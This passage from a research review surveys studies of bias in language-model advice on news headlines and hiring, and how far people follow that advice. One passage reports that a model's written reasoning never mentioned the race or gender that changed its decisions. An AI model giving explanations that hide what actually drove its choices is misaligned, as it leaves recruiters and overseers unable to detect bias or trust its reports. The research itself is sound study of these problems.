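| False, chatbot said false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True, chatbot said false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, chatbot said true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

This study suggests that the null result in the ChatGPT study had much to do with poor advice, though it was not a replication because the model, the conversation and the measure of belief were all different. Participants followed good verdicts, but a wrong verdict on a true headline moved them about as far as a correct one. Nobody rated the headlines a second time without a chatbot, so part of the change may have come from participants reconsidering on their own. That can't easily explain why trust in true headlines rose by about a point after a correct verdict and fell by about a point after a wrong one.

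In a smaller study, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), 67 people discussed news items with an AI system over a month. Their accuracy rose by 21% on average during the assisted sessions, but in the fourth week their unassisted accuracy on new items was 15.3% lower than at the start.

These experiments support the assumption that people follow a model's advice on headlines. None of them reports a gap between social groups, so they cannot show that advice widens one. He and colleagues found signs that reliance differed along party lines. In their first experiment, a correct verdict on a true headline raised trust less when both the headline and the chatbot were far from the participant's politics. In the second, trust in false headlines fell less when the headline suited the participant's politics. The effects were small, and DeVerna and colleagues found little sign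 of such differences among people who had no choice about seeing the fact-checks. If people also resist corrections to news they like about their own social group, reliance would be unequal there too.

### How well do artificial tasks predict behaviour?

Social scientists have long worried that people answer hypothetical questions one way and act another. The well-known study *Walking the Talk?* (2005), by the sociologists Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian, compared what employers in Milwaukee said with what they did. Pager had earlier sent pairs of young men to apply for entry-level jobs with 350 employers. The two men in each pair were of the same race and had similar credentials, but one, chosen at random, presented a criminal record.

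A later survey asked the same employers about a hypothetical applicant called Chad, who had served 12 months in prison for a drug felony. Brauer, Day and Hammond recount in *Do Employers “Walk the Talk” After All?* that 62% said they were somewhat or very likely to hire him. In the real applications, employers had called back 17% of the White men with a record and 5% of the Black men with a record. Pager and Quillian also found that employers gave similar answers whether Chad was White or Black, so the survey did not show the racial gap that appeared in the callbacks.

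They also reported that employers who said they were willing to hire Chad, the man described in the survey, were no more likely to have called back a man with a record. Researchers often cite this as proof that surveys don't predict behaviour, but Brauer and colleagues show that the data are too sparse for that conclusion. Only 156 employers had usable answers from both parts of the study, and together they had made just 11 callbacks, so the study could have missed even a strong link between what employers said and what they did. The two situations also differed, since the survey described only one man, while real employers could choose a similar applicant without a record.

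A study of Swiss citizenship votes had a much more encouraging result. Until 2003, voters in some Swiss municipalities received a short official description of each immigrant applying for citizenship, then decided by referendum whether to grant it. In *Who Gets a Swiss Passport?*, Hainmueller and Hangartner (2013) found that country of origin affected the results more than any other characteristic. MIT News reports that applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 40% less likely to succeed than otherwise similar applicants.

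Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, then asked people to judge hypothetical immigrants and compared the answers with the votes. The format that best matched the votes showed two immigrants side by side. On average, its estimates of each characteristic's effect were within two percentage points of the effects in the real votes.

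The Swiss survey closely resembled the real decision. Voters had also judged strangers from a short description, and a mistaken vote had little effect on them personally. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why this might matter: intentions may predict behaviour better when personal risk is low. Employers face more personal risk because they have to deal with the consequences of a bad hire.

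Both studies asked people to imagine the decision that the researchers wanted to predict. In the headline experiment, people judged headlines rather than imagining a hiring or medical decision. The Swiss result is therefore good evidence that realistic hypothetical decisions can predict real ones, but it offers little support for using headline judgments instead.

Small changes to a task can affect how people respond to AI. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people pictures of meals along with a simulated AI's explanations of whether the fat content was above a certain level. One kind of explanation gave examples of similar meals, and the other listed the main ingredients. When participants had to predict the AI's answer, which was the proxy task, 62% preferred the examples. When a separate group made their own judgment with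 the AI's advice, 63% preferred the lists.

The proxy task also missed a difference between the two kinds of explanation. Participants predicted the AI's answers equally well with examples and with lists. But when people made their own judgments and the AI's advice was wrong, they were right 63% of the time with examples and 48% with lists. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that predicting the AI's answer forces people to study its explanation, whereas people making a decision can skip the explanation and accept the advice. Even their "actual" task was an online exercise with nothing at stake, so the gap between a proxy task and decisions in a working clinic could well be larger.

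### Where judging headlines is the decision

Headlines have advantages for research. The right answer is known, which is rarely true of job applicants, and researchers can swap two groups in a headline without changing anything else. Headline ratings are also cheap to collect. At £6 an hour for about nine minutes each, 200 participants would cost roughly £180 before fees, and they produced 9,600 ratings. Pager's study needed 700 job applications, and the comparison with the survey depended on 11 callbacks.

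For some uses, a headline test is also close to the real task. He et al. describe social media companies moving away from human fact-checkers while people turn to chatbots such as Grok on the platforms. Zhou and Zhang point to search and moderation systems that may process a headline without its article. If such a system is less likely to accept true good news about African Americans than true good news about White people, it could wrongly flag more of the news about African Americans. The headline experiment measures this difference fairly directly, although researchers would still need to test newer models and real moderators.

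Swapping the groups in a headline makes a true headline false and a false one true, so a perfect judge has to change its answer. But a fair judge of job applications should give the same answer when only the name changes, because the applicant's qualifications are the same. A model could do well on one test and badly on the other.

Even the direction of a bias may differ between headlines and real decisions. Someone who expects White people to be better off than Black people might favour White applicants for a loan, because they seem more likely to repay it, but Black applicants for financial aid, because they seem more likely to need it. A gap on headlines is a good reason to suspect that a model's expectations about groups will affect its other judgments, but it doesn't show which group the model will favour or by how much. An employer who wants to know whether a model disadvantages Black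 applicants has to test it on job applications.

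## Which biases language models show in hiring tests, and where they come from

On the headline task, models leaned towards White people, as the participants did. Most tests on job applications do not show this lean. Chat models released since 2024 usually treat Black and White applicants about equally or slightly favour Black applicants, and they favour women more often than men. People tend to follow biased advice about applicants, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), so the direction of a model's bias matters as much as its size.

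### How a résumé audit works

Economists developed the method to study employers. They send out applications that are identical except for a name that suggests a race or gender, then count the replies. Researchers can give the same kind of application to a model. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models this way:

1. They collected about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States.
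2. For each job they invented four pairs of candidates. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one.
3. They told the model to act as a hiring manager, showed it one candidate at a time and asked for a "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.
4. They subtracted the share of Black candidates accepted from the share of White candidates accepted.

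Only pairs in which the two candidates get different answers affect the gap. GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, judged 24,024 pairs. It accepted only the White candidate in 953 of them and only the Black candidate in 443, so the gap was

(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points in favour of White candidates.

If race made no difference, the two counts would be about equal, and chance would almost never produce a split this uneven.

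GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, accepted only the White candidate in 871 pairs and only the Black candidate in 904. The gap is close to zero, but the model gave the two candidates different answers in 7% of pairs. Some of these differences may be noise, because models can answer the same request differently on different occasions. But someone could still miss out on an interview because of their name, even when neither group does better on average.

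### Since 2023, most chat models have stopped favouring White men

This table gives some of Gao and colleagues' results in percentage points. A positive number means an advantage for White candidates or men, and a negative number means an advantage for Black candidates or women.

| Model | Released | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | May 2023 | +2.1 | +1.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.4 | −5.8 |
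| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.6 | −1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | −3.0 | −0.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.6 | −0.7 |

None of the 13 models released after 2023 significantly favoured White candidates. Nine significantly favoured Black candidates, although two of those results are weak enough to be due to chance, given how many models the researchers tested. Ten of the 12 later models in the gender test favoured women.

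A single model from 2023 is weak evidence of a change over time, but an earlier study also suggests one. *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (2024) analysed more than two million emails that models wrote to tell applicants whether they had the job, and found that the models tended to favour White applicants.

The newer results also leave out many of the strongest models. GPT-5.4-mini is a small version of GPT-5.4, and Gao and colleagues switched off its reasoning. There seems to be no comparable published audit of the leading developers' best models from late 2026.

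The audit copied a field experiment in which the economists Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to large American employers. Distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points, almost exactly the same gap as GPT-3.5 showed. Gao and colleagues use a lower figure of 1.6 points, from comparing applications to the same employer, and conclude that GPT-3.5 was more biased than the employers.

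Either comparison is rough, because a gap of two percentage points is proportionally larger when few people succeed. GPT-3.5 accepted 91% of candidates, so a two-point gap meant only about 2% more acceptances for White candidates. In a 2004 experiment, employers replied to so few applicants that a gap of about three points meant 50% more callbacks for applicants with White-sounding names.

Knowledge at Wharton describes an audit by Prasanna Tambe and colleagues that used fuller applications, including interview transcripts. The researchers tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, changing only the names and pronouns in the applications. The models rated women and members of racial minorities slightly higher than White men, often by a few percentage points. The result held when the researchers removed the transcripts, reworded the prompts or described the hiring district as mostly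 White.

### Why some audits find the opposite

*Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) reports results in the other direction. White-associated names had the advantage in 85.1% of the tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%. Men's names had the advantage in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%.

Wilson and Caliskan's 2024 study used a different type of model, called an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar two texts are. They added names to 554 résumés, compared them with 571 job descriptions and selected the 10% of résumés most similar to each job. For each combination of model and occupation, they then checked whether one group was selected more often than chance would explain. The 85.1% is therefore the share of tests in which White names had a statistically significant advantage,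 whatever its size, not how often the models chose White applicants.

To reflect the American population, Wilson and Caliskan also chose White names that appeared about 5.5 times as often in a large body of text as the Black names. The models may therefore have been reacting partly to how rare the Black names were. This would still disadvantage Black applicants with rare names, but it would be a different problem from a negative association with Black people.

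Developers train chat models to give answers that people find acceptable, but they train embedding models to match texts. Training that discourages a chatbot from discriminating may therefore do little to reduce bias in a search tool built on an embedding model. An employer could use a search tool that ranks Black applicants lower, then a chatbot that slightly favours the Black applicants who get through.

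#### Choosing between two people

The way researchers ask a model to judge candidates can also change the result. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of hiring in Japan, describes an earlier experiment by David Rozado with 22 models and 70 professions, in which nearly all the models favoured women. Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, explains that the models showed this preference when they chose between a man and a woman, but rated men and women nearly equally when they assessed résumés one at a time.

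A small difference in ratings can decide many close contests. Suppose a model rates women 0.16 points higher than equally qualified men on a ten-point scale, and the difference between two candidates' scores otherwise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The woman would outscore the man about 56.4% of the time, yet an auditor who looked only at the ratings might reasonably call the model fair.

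Women were also chosen at that rate in Rozado's newer experiment, in which 20 models made almost 24,000 choices about matters such as promotions, mortgages and university places. Each pair of documents appeared twice, with the genders swapped, so the women's records were no better than the men's. For bad outcomes, such as layoffs and evictions, the models picked women 48.7% of the time. Differences between ethnic groups were tiny or absent.

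Order mattered about as much as gender, since the candidate listed first won 57.2% of the favourable decisions. Rozado swapped the genders, so order did not distort the gender result. An employer who asks about each pair only once doesn't have this protection, so listing candidates alphabetically could give Adams an advantage over Young.

#### Adding a real company

A model that shows little bias in a simple hiring test can show more in a realistic one. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first gave models résumés with an instruction not to discriminate, and the racial and gender gaps in interview rates were close to zero. When they added details such as the company's name, location and culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the gaps grew to as much as 12 percentage points, always in favour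 of Black candidates and women.

GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all developed racial gaps of six to nine points when the prompt included details about Meta. The gaps disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, but returned when the researchers also told them to be highly selective. Removing the language about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. Every prompt warned against discrimination, which may have contributed to the gaps, but the simple test used the same warning.

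The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés where Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and its written reasoning never mentioned either. A recruiter who read these explanations carefully would have had no reason to reject the advice, and could have detected the bias only by comparing many decisions.

Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the models internally. They found the patterns of activity associated with race and gender and moved them to a neutral midpoint while the model was running. This kept the gaps below 2.5 points, usually with little loss of general ability. The method requires access to a model's internal workings, which most employers who use a commercial chatbot don't have.

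#### Asking about pay instead of interviews

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five mostly older models estimated a salary for each version while playing either a regular recruiter or a senior hiring expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for men.

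GPT-4o-mini's estimates for men were $899 higher on average in the recruiter role, but in Gao and colleagues' audit, the same model was more likely to offer women an interview. The studies used different applications, but together they suggest that one model can favour men in one decision and women in another.

Part of the salary gap came from the adjectives in the résumés, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When Keita and colleagues gave both versions the same descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models in the recruiter role, but in only one of four in the expert role.

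The estimates may also involve statistical discrimination if they reflect what a model has learned about how much men and women earn. An employer who used them to set offers could then pay a woman less than an equally qualified man because other women are paid less.

### What these gaps would do to people's decisions

The rule from the first section shows why the direction matters. Suppose employers alone favour White applicants by 2.1 points, as in the large field experiment, and give a model's advice half the weight:

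| Model and test | Model gap | Assisted gap | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, Gao and colleagues | +2.1 | +2.1 | preserved bias |
| GPT-4o-mini, Gao and colleagues | −0.6 | +0.8 | narrower gap |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Gao and colleagues | −3.0 | −0.5 | slight reversal |
| Mistral Small, Karvonen and Marks | −11 | −4.5 | larger reversal |

None of these models would reinforce the employers' racial bias. The last one would replace it with a larger bias against White applicants, which is also unfair but isn't reinforcement. The figures are only illustrative, because they combine studies with different jobs and acceptance rates. They also assume that employers rely on the models equally for both groups.

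Age bias fits the claim that models reinforce human bias better, because people and models both favour younger applicants. Keita and colleagues cite a review of field experiments from 2005 to 2020 in which discrimination against older applicants was at least as severe as ethnic discrimination. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) found that all ten chat models they tested favoured younger applicants, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points. Whether a model's advice would widen the gap depends on whether the model's bias is larger than the human one, and these studies are too different to settle that.

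### What models learn from text and later training

The usual explanation for model bias is that models learn it from human writing. *How dated social beliefs enter modern news analysis through AI tools* (Savage, 2025) describes an unusually clear example, a program that learned to label news stories by topic from *New York Times* articles published between 1987 and 2007. The program applied the label "blacks" to a story about hatred of Asian people because the story contained the word "racism". It recognised stories that mentioned "Black Lives Matter" but missed those that used only "BLM", an abbreviation that came into use after its training articles were published.

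This program sorts articles rather than judging applicants, so it only illustrates how old categories can survive in new software. Bone and colleagues provide more direct evidence about hiring. They compared ten models before and after post-training, the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Each model chose which of two candidates to interview, and the researchers varied one candidate's name and graduation year.

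Before post-training, Gemma 3 favoured White over Black applicants by 7.1 points and Granite 4 by 6.5. Both had learned mainly by predicting text, so the result fits the usual explanation that models pick up bias from their training text. That explanation fits the other eight models less well, because they showed no consistent bias of that size.

Tambe and colleagues suggest that post-training may overcorrect: developers try to remove a bias against one group and end up favouring that group. Gao and colleagues think the reversal after 2023 is consistent with this, but neither team compared the same model before and after post-training. Bone and colleagues did, and their results support the theory only in part:

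| Model and applicants | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, Black applicants | −7.1 | −0.2 |
| Granite 4, Black applicants | −6.5 | +1.0 |
| Nemotron Nano 3, women | +3.3 | +9.8 |
| Granite 4, applicants over 45 | 0.0 | −10.0 |

For race, post-training mostly removed a disadvantage in two models. Excluding those two models, the average change across the group was close to zero. Nemotron's large preference for women looks more like overcorrection, but the model already favoured women before post-training.

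Eight of the ten models became less favourable to older applicants, and the average change across all ten was 3.6 points. This change is harder to explain as an attempt at fairness that went too far, since it seems unlikely that any developer intended it.

Post-training also made the models better at choosing candidates whose skills and experience matched the job. In Olmo, a model whose developer publishes intermediate versions, both this improvement and the age bias came mainly from the stage in which the model learns from example answers. Dropping that stage to reduce the bias would therefore also remove much of the improvement.

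Better judgement also made the models reject the same candidates more often. After post-training, the share of candidates rejected by at least nine of the ten models rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. It was 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones. If employers used these models, someone rejected by one employer could face much the same judgement at another.

#### Copying what people reportedly do

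A model can also pick up a bias from the information in its prompt. In *Mimicry Without Understanding* (2026), Yechiam and Tarabeih told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, of exactly equal value. They added that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then tended to favour Tenits too, although less strongly when doing so would cost them money.

In the next experiment, Yechiam and Tarabeih removed the evidence of a preference by telling the models that people chose 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, which anyone would do if the currencies were equal. The models still favoured Tenits about as strongly as before. In another experiment, reports about the gambling choices of 43 people influenced the models just as much as reports about the choices of 10,583 people.

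GPT-4o copied a human behaviour it had read about, even though the behaviour was called a bias. After reading the abstract of a paper which reported that people give losses about twice as much weight as equal gains, it gave losses 1.79 times as much weight, compared with 1.09 times when it had read nothing. But the prompt told the model to answer using only the information provided, so some of the copying may have come from following that instruction.

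These experiments concerned money, and the effect may not be as strong for race or gender. But they suggest that a model given an employer's past hiring decisions as guidance might copy an old preference, even if the employer had described it as a mistake.

### Biases that models develop on their own

Models can also form biases about groups that have no history. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a game that psychologists had designed for people. The player fills 40 job openings in an imaginary city. For each opening, the player chooses one of four applicants, each from a different invented group (Tufa, Aima, Reku or Weki), and then learns whether the hire succeeded. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success, whatever their group or the job.

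Suppose the first doctor is a Tufa and does well. A player might keep choosing Tufas for medical jobs and never find out that the other groups are just as good. The same can happen to the Wekis with cleaning jobs. After 40 choices the city is segregated, even though the groups never differed.

Wu and colleagues measured this with a stratification index. They sorted the jobs into four types and calculated how evenly each group was spread across them:

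index = 2 − average over the groups of H, where H = −Σ p log₂ p.

p is the share of a group's jobs that are of one type, and the sum covers all four types. A group spread evenly across the types has an H of 2, so a city where every group is spread evenly scores 0. If every group works in only one type of job, H is 0 and the city scores 2. The index is 0.82 if each group has 76% of its jobs in one type and the rest spread evenly, and 1.37 if that share is 90%.

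| Who made the choices | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Fair random assignment | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, with written reasoning | 0.89 |
| Average of the leading models tested | 1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without written reasoning | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Random assignment scores above zero because 40 choices are too few to come out perfectly even. The models' average was about 65% higher than the human score. Newer and larger models usually segregated the groups more than their predecessors, even though they did better on a standard test of social bias. Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem* reports that the same trend continued in later tests, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

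Old stereotypes are an unlikely explanation, because the groups were invented and the jobs a model gave each group varied a good deal between runs of the game. A co-author told *MIT Technology Review* that, for language models, generalising from limited data is "literally a lot of what they're optimized for". The same ability that lets a model learn a task from a few examples can lead it to generalise about a whole group from one or two people.

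The game also makes segregation unusually easy. Since 90% of hires succeed whatever the player does, sticking with the same group doesn't lower the success rate. Players are told they will be rewarded for successful hires, with no mention of fairness, so a model can segregate the city and still follow its instructions. When Wu and colleagues lowered the success rate to 10%, most models spread the groups more evenly. When they offered a bonus for variety, almost all the models scored lower on segregation than random assignment would. Simply asking the models to be fair helped much less.

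Wu and colleagues then made the groups truly different, with each one best at one type of job, which made sticking to early choices a more obvious mistake. After 40 rounds, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly named the best group 26.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Doubling the number of rounds didn't help.

Real applicants differ in more than their group, and this seems to reduce the problem. In a version of the game about placing refugees in cities, adding each person's age and education lowered the index by an average of 0.70, and adding hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42. Models relied less on ethnicity when they had other information, especially if it was relevant. An assistant that has a memory of past hires but little information about new applicants would be closer to the original game.

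Each run can produce a different stereotype, so a model that learns separately from its user would share the user's bias only by chance. Its advice could introduce a bias where there was none. But if the person and the model had both learned from the same first few hires, they might reach the same wrong conclusion, and the model would probably revise it less readily than the person.

Some biases depend on who or what wrote the résumé rather than on the applicant's social group. The University of Maryland (2026) reports an experiment with more than 2,200 résumés in which models favored résumés they had written over equally good ones by people or other models. An applicant could lose an interview for writing their own résumé, or for using a different chatbot from the employer's. If one social group used the employer's model more than another, this bias would also create a gap between the groups,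 which an audit that changed only the names would not detect.

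## People screening résumés with biased advice

An audit of a model can show which applicants it favours, but not how recruiters use its advice. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), the paper behind the University of Washington's announcement, Wilson, Sim and colleagues gave people advice with a known bias and recorded which applicants they picked.

### Five candidates and four minutes

The results cover 16 occupations and 528 people recruited through Prolific. Eight of the occupations were high-status jobs paying roughly $110,000 to $135,000 a year, such as nurse practitioner, and eight were low-status jobs paying roughly $30,000 to $35,000, such as housekeeper.

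In each trial, a participant read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Four candidates were qualified: two White men and two men from one other group (Black, Hispanic or Asian). The fifth had a work history suited to a different job, so anyone who chose him was probably not paying attention. Names and membership of student or cultural associations indicated each man's race. GPT-4o wrote the work histories, and 40 other people rated them so that the researchers could pick four of similar quality for each job.

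The advice was a green tick or a red cross for each candidate. Participants believed that it came from an AI model, but the researchers had decided where the ticks went. Everyone did the first trial without advice, then three more in random order:

- Neutral advice recommended one White and one non-White candidate.
- Moderately biased advice favoured one group about as strongly as three real embedding models had favoured White applicants in a simulation.
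- Severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

Wilson and colleagues also varied whether the bias matched or contradicted the stereotype that links White people with high-status work. Their labels are a little confusing for low-status jobs, where the moderate "stereotypical" advice favoured White candidates because the real models had favoured them. This table therefore sorts the advice by the group it favoured and gives the estimated probability that a participant chose mostly White candidates.

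| Advice | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.493 | 0.414 |
| Neutral | 0.488 | 0.537 |
| Moderate, favouring White candidates | 0.750 | 0.704 |
| Severe, favouring White candidates | 0.904 | 0.848 |
| Moderate, favouring non-White candidates | 0.250 | 0.227 |
| Severe, favouring non-White candidates | 0.093 | 0.138 |

People followed the advice whether it was biased for or against White candidates. For high-status jobs, the moderately biased advice favoured White candidates 74% of the time in one version and 26% in the other, and participants favoured them at almost exactly the same rates.

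### How strong was the reliance?

The choice of three made an even result impossible. Wilson and colleagues dropped every trial in which someone chose the unqualified candidate, so each remaining trial ended with two people from one group and one from the other. The selection rate was 100% for one group and 50% for the other. If p is the probability of choosing mostly White candidates, the average gap is

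group gap = 50p − 50(1 − p) = 100p − 50 percentage points.

For high-status jobs, the gap was −0.7 points without advice, +40 points with severe advice favouring White candidates and −41 points with severe advice in the opposite direction. The uneven choice exaggerates the gap in any single trial, but it can't explain why the average gap changed so much.

The study's best-known number, 90%, is how often people chose mostly White candidates. It is easy to misread as the share of interviews that went to White candidates, which was about 63% and would have been 67% if everyone had followed the advice.

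The rule from the first section gives an estimate of reliance. Someone who always followed the severe advice would choose mostly White candidates every time, so

0.904 = (1 − w) × 0.493 + w × 1, which gives w = 0.81.

Severe advice in the other direction also gives an estimate of 0.81. For low-status jobs, the two estimates are 0.74 and 0.67. All four are higher than the 0.41 to 0.65 from the forecasting task described earlier.

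The experiment gives little reason to think that obvious bias put many people off, although HR Dive quotes Wilson as saying, "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases." Participants matched the moderate advice more closely than the severe advice. But a constant reliance of 0.81 would predict 0.69 for moderate advice favouring White candidates, and the difference between that and the observed 0.750 could be chance.

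#### People who called the advice poor

Participants who rated the advice as poor after the task had still shifted their choices towards it. For high-status jobs, they were 44.6% less likely to choose mostly White candidates when severely biased advice favoured candidates of other races. However, only 8% of participants, about 42 people, gave that rating. They were spread over two kinds of job and two directions of bias, so the estimate may depend on about ten people.

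A larger group, 15%, said the advice was not important to their decisions. Severe advice that fitted the stereotype changed their choices by only 4% on average, while severe advice against it changed them by 49.3%. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people recognise a familiar bias more easily than an unfamiliar one. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on an exploratory analysis of another small group.

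#### The test that seemed to help

Participants also took an implicit association test, either before or after screening résumés. The test measures how quickly someone sorts words and pictures into paired categories, in this case racial groups and words such as "competent" or "unskilled". Those who took it first were about 13% more likely to favour Black or Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs. Employers already use such tests in bias training, so giving one before screening looks like a cheap remedy.

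The evidence that the order of the tasks mattered is weak. Its effect appeared to differ between high-status and low-status jobs, but none of the direct comparisons between the two orders was significant. There was also no sign that the order changed the effect of the advice. Taking the test first may have moved people's choices slightly towards less stereotypical candidates without making them rely less on the ticks. Their test scores did not help predict their decisions either.

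### Introduced bias more than reinforcement

Participants showed no detectable gap when they screened résumés for high-status jobs without advice. Biased advice created a gap in whichever direction the advice was biased. In this report's terms, the experiment shows introduced bias and strong reliance, but it does not show that advice reinforced a bias people already held.

The finding of "no detectable gap" is fairly imprecise. A rough calculation from the published regression gives a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. The racial gap in the large field experiment with American employers was only about two points, so Wilson and colleagues could easily have missed a gap of realistic size.

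People may also show less bias in an experiment than at work. The non-White candidates' résumés named organisations such as a Black student union, while the White candidates' résumés never stated their race, so some participants may have guessed that the study was about race. Malmö University's *Recruiters selected non-White applicants in experimental study* describes a Swedish experiment in which even working recruiters did not show the expected preference for White applicants.

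The other complication concerns low-status jobs. People deciding alone chose mostly White candidates 41.4% of the time, a gap of about nine points in favour of non-White candidates, which fits the stereotype. Severe advice in the same direction widened the gap to 36 points. If the original lean was real, the advice reinforced it. But the lean disappeared when people received neutral advice, and the difference between deciding alone and receiving neutral advice was not significant, so this is weak evidence of reinforcement.

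### When following the advice costs nothing

The most serious objection to the experiment is that the qualified candidates were almost equally good. A participant who couldn't choose between them had no reason to ignore the recommendation. Wilson and colleagues never recommended the unqualified candidate, so they could not test whether people would follow biased advice that favored a worse candidate.

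Suppose a tick adds one point to a candidate's score on a ten-point scale, and the difference between two candidates' scores otherwise follows a bell curve. If the standard deviation of that difference is 0.75 points, the candidate with the tick wins 91% of the time. If it is three points, the candidate with the tick wins only 63% of the time. The estimate of 0.81 therefore probably applies to close decisions and would be too high for a pool in which some applicants are clearly better.

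But close decisions are common in hiring, especially around the cut-off for an interview, and an applicant who loses every one because of race has a serious complaint. Matching the candidates also ensured that qualifications could not explain any gap.

Because the candidates are interchangeable, the design also can't measure the benefits of good advice. In *Better Together* (2025), finalists whom employers selected with information from AI interviews passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than finalists selected from résumés. An employer would want to weigh such an improvement against any wider gap.

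#### Ticks, online workers and missing trials

Wilson and colleagues simulated the advice instead of taking it from a model, so their experiment doesn't show which way a current chatbot would lean. The moderate bias came from embedding models, and chat models often lean differently. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* describes one audit in which seven of ten chat models were biased against men in at least one industry. Simulation did let the researchers vary the bias precisely, which is difficult with a live model. But a live model would also give reasons, and the earlier experiment with written explanations suggests that these could make people rely on the advice more.

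The participants earned $8.65 for about 25 minutes and would never meet the people they chose. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* describes them as recruiters, but most were not. Some had experience of hiring or managing people, but this did not noticeably affect their decisions. Professional recruiters might be more careful because they are accountable for their choices, but they might also have learned to trust a tool that saves them time.

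Wilson and colleagues excluded a third of the original 2,300 trials from their analysis. They removed 345 because the participant had chosen the unqualified candidate, and another 429 because of an error in how often the neutral and moderate advice had recommended candidates in the first wave of the study. These exclusions are unlikely to explain the main result. The second did not affect the severe trials. If the first removed 15% of the severe trials, and all of those participants would otherwise have gone against the advice, the 90% figure would fall only to about 77%.

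Finally, the trial without advice always came first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison. But the neutral trials were mixed in with the biased ones and gave nearly the same result as the trial without advice for high-status jobs, which mostly addresses this concern.

### Experiments where the advice could be wrong

*Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2022) used a task with correct answers. Online workers read eight real biographies and picked the four people who belonged to a given occupation. The other four people had an occupation that is easily confused with it, such as physicians when the workers were looking for surgeons. Men and women were equally common in both groups.

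Some workers decided alone, and others saw recommendations from a neural network, a simpler model based on which words appear in a text, or a program that chose at random. Neither text classifier was a modern language model. The table gives the gap in percentage points. A positive number means that women who belonged to the occupation were more likely than men to be among the four picks.

| Occupation and adviser | People alone | Model alone | People with advice |
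|---|---|---|---|
| Paralegal, simpler model | +9 | +23 | +15 |
| Paralegal, neural network | +9 | +11 | +3 |
| Surgeon, simpler model | −6 | −16 | −16 |
| Surgeon, neural network | −6 | −7 | −3 |
| Teacher, simpler model | +10 | +4 | +7 |
| Teacher, neural network | +10 | +3 | +2 |

The first row shows the pattern expected from reinforcement. People already favoured women as paralegals, the model favoured them more, and its advice moved people towards its own gap, with an implied reliance of 0.43. The simpler model also produced a significant gap in favour of male surgeons where people alone had none. For teachers, advice from both models narrowed the human gap, as the rule predicts for models less biased than their users.

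Other results don't fit the rule well. The neural network favoured female paralegals more than people without advice did, yet people who saw its advice had a smaller gap than either. People who saw random advice favoured male surgeons by 13 points, even though the random program's own gap was only four points. With about 400 qualified men and 400 qualified women per occupation, each figure has a margin of error of roughly seven points, so chance could explain much of this. Chance could also explain the difference between +9 and +15 in the first row, so the clearest example of reinforcement is tentative.

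The experiment gives a better answer to the objection that people lost nothing by following advice. When the simpler model was wrong, people's choices still matched it 70% to 81% of the time, depending on the occupation. When random advice was wrong, they matched it 56% to 67% of the time. People would have made some of these mistakes anyway, but the difference suggests that they also accepted bad advice. They still benefited overall. With the simpler model, their success at identifying surgeons rose from 61% to 74%, even as the gap grew. With the neural network, success rose only to 68%, but there was no significant gap.

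#### Correcting a biased score

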